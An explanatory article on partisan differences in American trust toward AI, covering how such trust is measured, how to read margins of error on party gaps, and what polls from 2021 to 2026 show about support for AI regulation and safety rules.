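# Partisan divides in trust toward AI and their effect on safety policy

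## What trust in AI means and how a partisan gap is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally takes human intelligence. Most people now use it through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which answer questions in ordinary prose. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a system that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text. In the United States, both the mostly conservative Republicans and the more liberal Democrats are wary of AI. In a September 2026 poll by the polling centre AP-NORC, majorities of both groups said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Since 2024, though, the two sides have begun to differ over which AI companies, officials and rules they trust. These differences affect who uses AI and which AI laws pass.

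Nearly all the evidence comes from opinion polls, which are easy to misread. Two pollsters can both report that Americans distrust AI after asking about different things, and a difference of several points between the parties can be due to chance in who answered.

### Five objects of trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) calls trust "an umbrella term". Polls on AI cover trust in at least five different things, and often don't distinguish between them.

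The broadest object of trust is the technology itself. Bullock and colleagues measured this by averaging 1,099 American adults' trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing programs in a 2023 survey. Trust in a chatbot's answers is narrower because it concerns only their accuracy. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports how one set of respondents judged several statements about AI systems that generate text and images. About 49% agreed that such systems can produce reliable content, but only 29% agreed that their design serves the public's best interest.

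Trust in the companies that build AI and trust in the government to regulate it are also distinct. In the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked separately about confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly and confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The question about government covers both its good faith and its ability, which people may rate differently. On Bullock and colleagues' seven-point scales, trust in governments averaged 3.1, while agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI rules averaged 4.8.

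Trust in AI can also mean trust in the experts who warn or reassure the public about it. In *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, Walter and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rate AI scientists on qualities such as credibility, prudence and readiness to correct their own errors, and compared the ratings with those for climate scientists and for scientists in general.

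Ruth, an invented survey respondent, is a bookkeeper in Ohio who votes Republican. She asks a chatbot about tax forms most days and trusts its answers because she has checked them and found them right. But she expects AI as a whole to do her grandchildren more harm than good, and she thinks AI companies would release anything that sold. In 2024 she had no faith in the federal government to regulate AI, but she has more now that her party holds the White House. She listens to university researchers who warn about AI, but not to a company's chief scientist who says there is nothing to worry about.

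A person can honestly answer yes or no when a pollster asks whether they "trust AI", depending on which kind of AI comes to mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people for the first kind they thought of, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos.

Measuring trust in government, AI companies and the technology separately changes what researchers find. In Bullock and colleagues' data, trust in government had almost no correlation with wanting to slow AI development down. This was because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trusted AI companies were less keen on slowing AI, so the two tendencies offset each other. Once the researchers held the other kinds of trust constant, along with age, politics and other traits, one standard deviation (the usual unit for how widely answers spread) more trust in government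 went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for a slowdown. The same increase in trust in companies went with 0.27 less support, and in trust in the technology with 0.37 less. A single survey cannot show that trust causes these views, but a general question about trust would have missed these differences.

### AI safety and the two meanings of bias

AI safety means work and rules to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Pollsters often use the phrase more loosely. Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, combined "AI safety and data security" in one survey item, so people worried about stolen passwords and people worried about losing control of AI would both have said yes.

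"AI bias" is more confusing because people use it for two unrelated faults. Algorithmic discrimination is an AI system treating people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, as when a hiring program marks down applications from women. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) used this meaning when it told respondents that some AI programs had "unintentionally treated some groups in a biased way", and gave race and gender as examples. Political slant is a lean toward one party or ideology in an AI model's output, as when a chatbot describes one party's tax plan more favorably than the other's. Perceived slant is the lean that readers report seeing, which may not match what researchers measure.

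A system can have either fault without the other. If a pollster asks only whether people worry about "biased AI", equal shares of Democrats and Republicans might say yes while thinking of different faults and wanting different laws.

### Parties, gaps and polarization

Party identification is the party a survey respondent names. Pew asks people whether they consider themselves a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else, and then asks those who named neither party which one they lean toward. Independents who choose a side are called leaners. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* reports that 27% of adults identified as Democrats, 27% as Republicans and 45% as independents in 2025. That 45% was made up of 20% of adults who leaned Democratic, 15% who leaned Republican and 10% who leaned neither way.

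A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give a particular answer. If 53% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans distrust AI companies, the gap is 8 points. The gap can also reverse direction. On Pew's question about the government as regulator, it was nearly as wide in 2026 as in 2024, but the other party had more doubters.

Issue polarization occurs when the two parties' supporters move apart on a question over time. Measuring it requires asking the same question on at least two dates, since even a large gap in one poll doesn't show whether the gap has grown. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the partisan gap in doubts about AI companies grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026.

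The partisan gap can widen even if nobody changes their mind about AI, because people also change parties. Gallup found that between 2024 and 2025, the share of adults who leaned Republican fell by three points and the share who leaned Democratic rose by three. If some of those who moved already distrusted AI companies, their move alone could raise distrust among Democrats and lower it among Republicans. To tell whether people changed their minds or their party, researchers have to interview the same people at both dates.

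Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, regardless of the issue. It can be strong even where the parties agree. For example, a Democrat and a Republican may both want AI companies to test their systems before release, but each may still oppose a testing bill because the other party wrote it.

### The margin of error of a gap

Pollsters interview a sample, which will differ somewhat from the whole population by chance, and the margin of error describes how much. At the usual 95% level, about 95 of every 100 polls done the same way would fall within that margin of the true figure.

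Suppose a pollster interviews 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans and gets the answers above, 53% and 45%. Each figure has a margin of about 4.9 points, and the gap takes in the luck of both samples. The formula for comparing two independent samples, which Franklin (2002) sets out in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, fits this case because nobody is in both groups:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

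Here p₁ and p₂ are the two parties' answers written as proportions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers interviewed. The factor 1.96 sets the 95% level. Putting in the numbers:

1.96 × √[ (0.53 × 0.47)/400 + (0.45 × 0.55)/400 ] = 1.96 × 0.0352 = 0.069

The gap is therefore 8 points, give or take 6.9, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. The poll is fair evidence that a gap exists, but it measures the size poorly. Newspaper readers are unlikely to realize this, because the margin of error printed under a poll of 800 people is about 3.5 points and applies to the whole sample. In its guide *Measuring Sub Group Preferences* (2022), AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, asks journalists to report each subgroup's sample size, "even for larger groups such as Democrats".

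That calculation assumes a simple random sample, but some kinds of people rarely answer polls, so pollsters weight the data to correct the imbalance. For example, if they have reached half as many young men as they should, they count each one twice. Weighting makes the results less precise, because an unusual young man also counts twice. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variability the design effect. In an example from Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 are only as precise as 667 interviews from a simple random sample, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. The same design effect would increase the margin on the 8-point gap from 6.9 to about 8.5 points, and the poll would no longer establish that the parties differ.

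A design effect of that size is not unusual. The AP-NORC poll of September 2026 interviewed 2,140 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 2.1 points, but AP-NORC reported 2.9, which is what a simple random sample of roughly 1,140 would give. According to Langer Research Associates, many published polls leave out the design effect and so understate their margins of error.

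A change in a gap is even less certain, because it is calculated from four percentages. Suppose the same pollster interviews another 800 people a year later and finds that the gap has grown from 8 points to 16. Each gap has a margin of error of about 6.9 points, so the change has a margin of √(6.9² + 6.9²), or about 9.8 points before any weighting. The 8-point increase is smaller than that, so it may be due to chance alone.

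Larger samples reduce the margin of error. Pew's 2026 survey had more than 2,200 respondents on each side, including people who lean toward a party, and its margins after weighting were 2.3 points for Republicans and 2.2 for Democrats. The margin is then roughly 3.2 points for the gap between the parties and about 4.5 points for a change in that gap between two surveys of similar precision. In samples of this size, a 4-point gap can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter in politics.

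Comparing the parties on many questions can also produce gaps by chance. If the parties did not differ on any of 20 questions, testing each at the 95% confidence level would still produce about one "significant" gap on average. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises waiting to see whether other polls show the same surprising result, and trusting a pattern across many surveys more than a comparison of any two.

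### Wording, leaners and sponsors

A poll's margin of error covers only random sampling error. Polls on AI and party can also mislead because of how they word questions, how they classify independents who lean toward a party, and the interests of whoever paid for them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), a review of the field by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, found that results depend heavily on framing.

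Small changes in the wording of a survey question can look like changes in opinion. In August 2024, 62% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively, and in February 2026, 67% did. In March 2025, Pew asked a separate sample how much they trusted "the U.S." to do so, and 47% expressed distrust (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Distrust may have fallen and then risen to some extent, but the 2025 figure is more likely lower because people think better of their country than of its government and because the answer options differed.

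The alternatives a poll offers matter even more. In mid-2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which a federal measure overrides state laws on the same matter. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, polled voters in early June, and its *New Poll* reported that 76% preferred a single national policy. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025) shows that the poll also asked whether a "fragmented patchwork" of state laws would make it harder to beat China.

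Days earlier, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had published a seemingly opposite result. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that Americans of all political persuasions strongly opposed a ban on state "AI safety laws". The results can both be true, because a person might reasonably want a single national rule and still oppose the ban. TechNet compared one national rule with many state rules, whereas the ban would have removed state rules with no national ones to replace them.

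Leaners affect both the size of a gap and its margin of error. If 60% of Democrats and 50% of Democratic leaners distrusted AI companies, against 40% of Republicans and 45% of Republican leaners, the gap would be 20 points without leaners and 14 with them, based on Gallup's party shares for 2025. In a poll of 1,000 adults, leaving leaners out would cut the Democrats from about 470 to 270 and the Republicans from about 420 to 270, raising the margin of error on the earlier 8-point gap from 6.6 points to 8.4. Pew counts leaners with the parties, while Eom and colleagues report independents separately, so the two surveys define "Republicans" differently.

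Groups on every side of this debate sponsor polls in which they have a stake. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic-aligned firm, made respondents choose between help for workers and incentives for technology companies. According to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, the poll described the incentives with the phrase "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". ITIF also noted that the firm's last slide identified which messages raised support for Democrats. ITIF's complaint about the wording is sound, but ITIF is an advocate too. Its dismissal of a question on superintelligent AI as science fiction is an opinion about AI rather than about polling.

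The AI Policy Institute, whose *New Polling* covers eight states, says its purpose is to educate people about the urgent need for AI oversight, and it has a sister organization for advocacy. The Institute for Family Studies had publicly warned against preemption before it polled on it. It acknowledged this in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* and said it had tried to word every question neutrally.

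A poll sponsored by a group with a stake in the result can still be accurate, and such groups often ask about bills that neutral pollsters ignore. Readers can check the result by reading the full question, seeing which alternatives it offered, and looking for a similar result from a pollster with nothing to gain. How the sponsor found its respondents also matters, because people who opt into an online poll select themselves. PBS's *Your Guide to Understanding Polls* warns that figures without a margin of error may describe little beyond the people who replied.

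## How Republicans and Democrats differ in concern about AI and trust in it

Pew Research Center has asked Americans nearly the same question about AI since 2021, which makes it possible to track how each party's views have changed. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the share was 38% in December 2022, reached 52% by the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, it was 52%.

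In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do, but it later dropped the explanation. That change cannot account for the jump in concern, because people answered the new wording in December 2022 almost the same way they had answered the old wording a year earlier. Concern rose over the following months, when ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022, was making AI a regular news story.

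### Concern about AI

Republicans were more worried about AI at first. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, and Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* puts the Republican figure about 15 points higher. Concern then rose in both parties, reaching 46% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans by the summer of 2023. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 adults and found the parties about equally concerned, at 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans. Anderson and Bishop show that the gap closed because concern fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 among Democrats.

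Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded the Democrat Joe Biden as president in January 2025, between those two surveys. Some Republicans may have become less concerned about AI because their own party was in charge. But party loyalty does not explain the earlier rise in concern. Between 2021 and 2023, under Biden, concern rose 15 points among Democrats and about as much among Republicans.

Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans since June 2025, when the parties were tied, though polls differ widely on the size of the gap. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In a YouGov survey for The Economist on September 18–21, 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious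 (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Those are gaps of 21 and 24 points, but other questions produce much smaller ones. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center, 2026). In another Economist poll, in May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's effect on the United States over ten years and found a 5-point gap in the summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

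| Pollster and date (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Very or somewhat concerned | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Pew Research Center, February | AI will be bad for society | 43% | 37% | 6 |
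| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will be bad for the U.S. | 41% | 36% | 5 |

The two Quinnipiac rows come from the same people's answers to one question, which let them say they were very, somewhat, not so or not at all concerned. The gap between the parties is 21 points when only "very" is counted and 11 when "somewhat" is included. Most Republicans are worried about AI too, but more of them than Democrats choose the milder answer. The September figure from The Economist's poll also counts only people who chose the strongest wording, so it probably exaggerates the parties' difference on whether AI is a worry at all.

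The 21-point gap in March and the 24-point gap in September come from different questions, so they do not show that the gap grew. Annenberg asked the same questions in the spring and summer of 2026, and 93% of its spring respondents answered again in the summer. The share expecting AI to harm the country went from 45% to 41% among Democrats and from 38% to 36% among Republicans. The measured gap narrowed from 7 points to 5, but both measurements have a margin of error of about 7 points, so the actual gap may not have changed.

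The parties have swapped sides on concern about AI. They have probably also moved apart since June 2025, when they were tied, but confirming that would require later results by party from the same Pew question. Pew released its June 2026 results by age.

### Trust in AI's answers and in AI companies

Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, but the two parties trust the information it generates about equally. In the Quinnipiac poll, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 28% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought they could hardly ever trust it. The difference in worry therefore does not come from different views of how often AI is right. Chatbot use is also similar, with 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's February survey saying they used one.

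In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of adults told Pew that they had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But Gottfried and colleagues report that this share fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, which is an example of issue polarization.

In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of America's most visible companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In the May 2026 ranking it scored 12 points higher, according to Axios. It is a coincidence that Pew's gap in doubts about AI companies also went from 1 point to 12, as Pew counts the people who give an answer, while Harris compares average scores.

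The party gap also widened for Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, and for Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a gap of only 1 point. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. John Gerzema, who heads The Harris Poll, said that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". He meant that Republicans had come to rate them more highly relative to Democrats, after a decade in which large technology companies had seemed more progressive.

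It is unclear why Anthropic is an exception. Early in 2026 the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift limits on military and surveillance uses of its technology. That dispute may have kept it from gaining the Republican goodwill that other AI firms gained, or led some Democrats to rate it higher than they otherwise would have. But most of the people rating Anthropic have never used its product. In Pew's February survey, only 6% of adults said they used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Their ratings depend mostly on what they have heard about the company, and the small partisan gap could also mean that many had heard little.

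Harris also asked people how their opinion of AI had changed over the past year, and 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said it had become more positive. These answers rely on memory, so they are weaker evidence than Pew's two surveys, but they point in the same direction.

Democrats are more critical of the industry on other questions too, partly because Republicans are more likely to have no view. Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Only 4% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans said yes. Among Democrats, 54% said no, compared with 35% of Republicans, while 56% of Republicans said they did not know enough to judge. Republicans without an opinion could move in either direction if they hear more about the industry.

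### Trust in the government to regulate AI

Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, the reverse of 2024. In August 2024, with Biden in office, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, with Trump in office, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said so. The share fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 20 points among Democrats.

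By March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, Republicans had probably overtaken Democrats in trusting the government to regulate AI. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults that month, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted "the U.S.," rather than its government, a lot or some to regulate AI effectively. Republicans were also more trusting the following year, in answer to the original question about the government.

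In the same March survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 33% of Republicans. Democrats had more trust in the EU than in their own country, which suggests that their doubts were about who was regulating AI in Washington rather than about AI regulation itself.

If this kind of trust depends on which party holds the presidency, doubters should always be more common in the party that doesn't hold it. They were, under both Biden and Trump. Most of the change between 2024 and 2026 disappears when people are grouped by whether their party held the presidency rather than by party name. Over that period, the share of doubters rose from 54% to 61% in the president's party and from 70% to 74% in the other party.

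A short calculation separates the effect of being out of power from any lasting difference between the parties. Call the extra doubt that goes with being out of power *w*, and the extra doubt that goes with being a Republican *r*. In 2024 Republicans had both, and in 2026 Democrats had *w* while Republicans had *r*:

2024: w + r = 70 − 54 = 16

2026: w − r = 74 − 61 = 13

Adding the two equations gives w = 14.5, so r = 1.5. Being out of power is associated with about 14.5 points more doubt, and being a Republican with only about 1.5 points more.

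However, two equations with two unknowns like these always have a solution, so the calculation describes the pattern but doesn't prove what caused it. The presidency changed hands only once between the surveys, and AI policy changed with it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. A Democrat might have lost confidence because the president is a Republican or because he isn't doing what that Democrat wants. Surveys under a Democratic president who also left AI companies alone would help distinguish these explanations.

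There is evidence that people's views of the government's AI policy depend on the policy itself and not only on party loyalty, since many Republicans were dissatisfied even though their own party was in charge. In the Quinnipiac poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, while fewer than one in ten in either party said it had done too much. Republicans are "generally divided", according to CBS News, on whether government policy will make sure that AI is used appropriately.

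So party loyalty raises or lowers people's confidence in the government as a regulator, from a baseline that is low in both parties. The parties switched sides between 2024 and 2026, but the gap between them did not grow, going from 16 points to 13. Confidence in the companies did polarize, after starting at similar levels in both parties.

### Why polls taken months apart disagree

Results vary even more across polls that ask whether people like AI than across polls about concern. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 49% of registered voters viewed AI favorably in a December 2025 survey of 1,000 by Navigator, a Democratic-aligned polling project. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters less than three months later, only 26% had a positive view and 46% had a negative one (Fortune, 2026).

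Opinion is unlikely to have fallen that quickly. In NBC's poll, 28% of voters reported neither a positive nor a negative view, compared with 11% of women in Navigator's poll, so much of the difference may come from how easily respondents could stay neutral. Navigator also recruited from an opt-in online panel, and young people who join such panels may like technology more than others their age. Younger men in its sample were especially keen on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in NBC's poll, negative views exceeded positive ones by more than 40 points among both men and women aged 18 to 34.

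In Navigator's results, AI's net rating, the favorable share minus the unfavorable share, was +17 among Republicans, +2 among Democrats and −8 among independents. The 15-point difference between the parties is roughly equivalent to an ordinary partisan gap of 7 or 8 points, because someone who goes from liking AI to disliking it counts twice in a net rating, lowering the favorable share and raising the unfavorable one. Independents were also the most negative about AI in an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, which found unfavorable views among 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats (Fox News, 2026).

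Some polls disagree less than they appear to. In 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, while 71% said much the same in The Economist's May poll. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, an answer the Economist figures do not include. Without the unsure respondents, Pew's share would be about 75%. The 64% who said "too fast" in AP-NORC's September poll is lower than the Economist figure and Pew's adjusted share partly because 8% said AI was developing too slowly, compared with 2% in each of the other two polls.

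Party gaps vary partly because polls differ in how they treat leaners, the independents who lean toward a party. Pew groups leaners with that party, while Quinnipiac reports all independents separately. In Quinnipiac's poll, 42% of independents were very concerned about AI. If leaners had answered like independents as a whole, adding them to the parties in Gallup's 2025 proportions would have changed Quinnipiac's figures to about 46% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans, narrowing the gap from 21 points to 13. The true effect is probably smaller because leaners usually resemble the party they lean toward, but it is one reason Pew's gaps are narrower.

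The make-up of the parties matters less than one might expect. Axios suggested that Democrats' growing skepticism partly reflects young people, who lean left and fear for entry-level jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among those 65 and over fell from 61% to 59%. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 19 points to 4.

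If the share of under-30s were 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share of people over 65 were 10 points lower, age would have added 1.9 points to the Republican lead in concern in 2023 (a tenth of the 19-point gap between the two age groups) and 0.4 points in 2026. That 1.5-point reduction is far too small to explain how a 13-point Republican lead disappeared.

Differences in sex, knowledge of AI and age explain little of the 21-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in Quinnipiac's poll, so Democrats and Republicans who are similar in all three probably differ in concern too. Women were more often very concerned than men, by 44% to 32%, but even if women were 60% of Democrats and only 45% of Republicans, this would produce a gap of just 1.8 points. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most concerned, and more Democrats than Republicans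 said they did. If each party's supporters were as concerned as the average for their level of knowledge, the gap would be 1.4 points. Age contributes almost nothing, since between 31% and 39% of every generation were very concerned, with no steady rise or fall with age.

Events can change how people answer from one poll to the next. During the month of The Economist's September survey, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing against one. Some respondents may have called AI's risks very serious partly to express a view of Trump. Yet AP-NORC's poll of the same month found concern about AI's speed in both parties, which again suggests that the question asked affects answers at least as much as the news does.

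Chance still explains much of the variation in the partisan gaps that polls report. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,150 adults in March, with margins of error of 6.7 points for Republicans and 5.9 for Democrats, which imply a margin of about 8.9 points for the gap between them. Two such polls could easily report gaps of 3 and 15 points when the true gap was 9 both times. Many people also answer inconsistently. Annenberg asked the same respondents about AI's effect on the country in the spring and the summer, and the correlation between their answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many respondents may therefore have guessed or changed their minds within those four months.

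Party switching accounts for only part of the changes in trust. Gallup's figures show a net shift of about 3 in every 100 adults from the Republican side to the Democratic side. If all of them already doubted the government's ability to regulate AI, their move would have cut the share of doubters among Republicans by about 2 points and raised it among Democrats by about 3. In Pew's surveys, the share fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats, so most of that reversal must have come from people who changed their minds. Confidence in the companies moved less, and under the same extreme assumption, party switching would explain about two-fifths of the change in each party.

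## Where voters of both parties agree on AI rules and where they split

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well but still want it to regulate more. In an October 2026 survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Republican and Democratic voters agree most on rules that would keep AI safe and under human control. They differ more over AI's harm to the environment and over how much it matters that the United States stays ahead of China. Support for slowing AI down can shrink when a pollster mentions China, so the wording of a poll question is especially important.

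### Support for more regulation

In Navigator's poll, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation. People who want more rules don't necessarily dislike AI, since 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who said they loved the technology also wanted more regulation. Navigator is aligned with Democrats, but Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, got a similar total. Its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation of AI at nearly two-thirds of voters in September 2026.

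A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on October 5 found that most voters wanted new AI regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). About 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation, according to a Taiwanese news report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). A third of Republicans said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

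The partisan gap was 13 points in Navigator's poll and 19 in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. It was 22 points in Annenberg's summer survey, which asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some Republicans who want more rules may have heard that question as a criticism of Trump and answered "about the right amount." Annenberg reports that the share of Republicans who said "too little" had risen 5 points since the spring. That increase could be chance, but there is no sign here that Republicans are turning against regulation.

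Few Trump voters want no AI regulation. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13% of them said in May that the federal government should stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. However, those two answers could lead to very different laws, because a company can satisfy a broad principle by publishing a policy, whereas a strict rule might stop it from releasing a model.

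In an AP-NORC poll published in October, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. About half said the same about promoting innovation. Labow reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three goals. But Ortutay and Sanders found that Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm, and Republicans on economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

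In the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. So the parties can be 22 points apart on the speed of AI and still agree that the government should keep it under control. A Republican who is comfortable with the pace may still want a way to shut down a dangerous system, because it would make fast development safer.

### Support for particular rules

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, ran the most detailed poll on particular rules, surveying 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). In that poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Among all respondents, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that it can be controlled.

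The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) includes responses from 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. At that sample size, the 5-point gap on the off switch has a margin of error of about 5.2 points even before weighting, so the parties may not differ on it. The widest gap in the survey was on export controls, which restrict the sale of AI software and hardware to other countries and were supported by 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. That 11-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 7 points, and on this issue it was Republicans who wanted more government control.

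Voters are less sure who should make the rules. *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026) reported strong bipartisan support for a new federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of whether AI models are safe. The respondents were voters in political battlegrounds, according to the Washington Examiner, so they do not represent the whole country.

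A new agency looks less popular when people can compare it with other options. When Navigator asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency, and 21% chose AI companies. Someone may support a new agency because it is better than nothing and still prefer a different regulator.

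Opinion on state laws is similarly conditional. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% of adults wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Republicans and Democrats were equally unlikely to choose the states. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's poll, half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let states keep their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Most people who want the federal government to lead apparently don't want states to wait for federal rules.

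In other polls, voters have chosen between safety and innovation as general priorities. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of a survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, reports that 80% of Democrats, 73% of Republicans and 77% of independents put safety first. The document names no pollster or sponsor. Its description of the method closely matches the AI Policy Institute's for its June poll, including the weighting by attention checks, which suggests but does not prove that the same group ran both polls.

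That question didn't define "safety". Gallup's 2025 question was somewhat more specific, asking whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Gallup reports that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said it should. In both polls, large majorities of voters in each party favored caution.

### Safety, speed and China

Slowing AI development divides voters more than regulating it does, especially if another country might then take the lead. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they split over whether it would be acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

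*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports Politico's September polling results for people who voted for Donald Trump or his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, in 2024. In that polling, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. Harris voters favored pausing AI development over continuing to build powerful systems by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were much more evenly divided, at 44% to 40%.

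At least 16% of Trump voters saw a moderate or greater risk without wanting a pause, since 60% saw that level of risk and 44% wanted a pause. The same subtraction gives at least 12% of Harris voters. These voters may think a pause would not work, or that a rival country would build the dangerous system anyway.

Republicans care more about American leadership in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to lead. The same warning about China should therefore persuade more Republicans than Democrats to accept fast development, even if both groups believe it equally.

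Many Americans want both AI safety and US leadership in AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that, of 1,202 adults Quinnipiac surveyed in late September, 81% said safety should come before innovation and 69% said staying ahead of China was important. These shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have given both answers. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes similarly broad support for American leadership. Neither result shows what people would give up if they could not have both.

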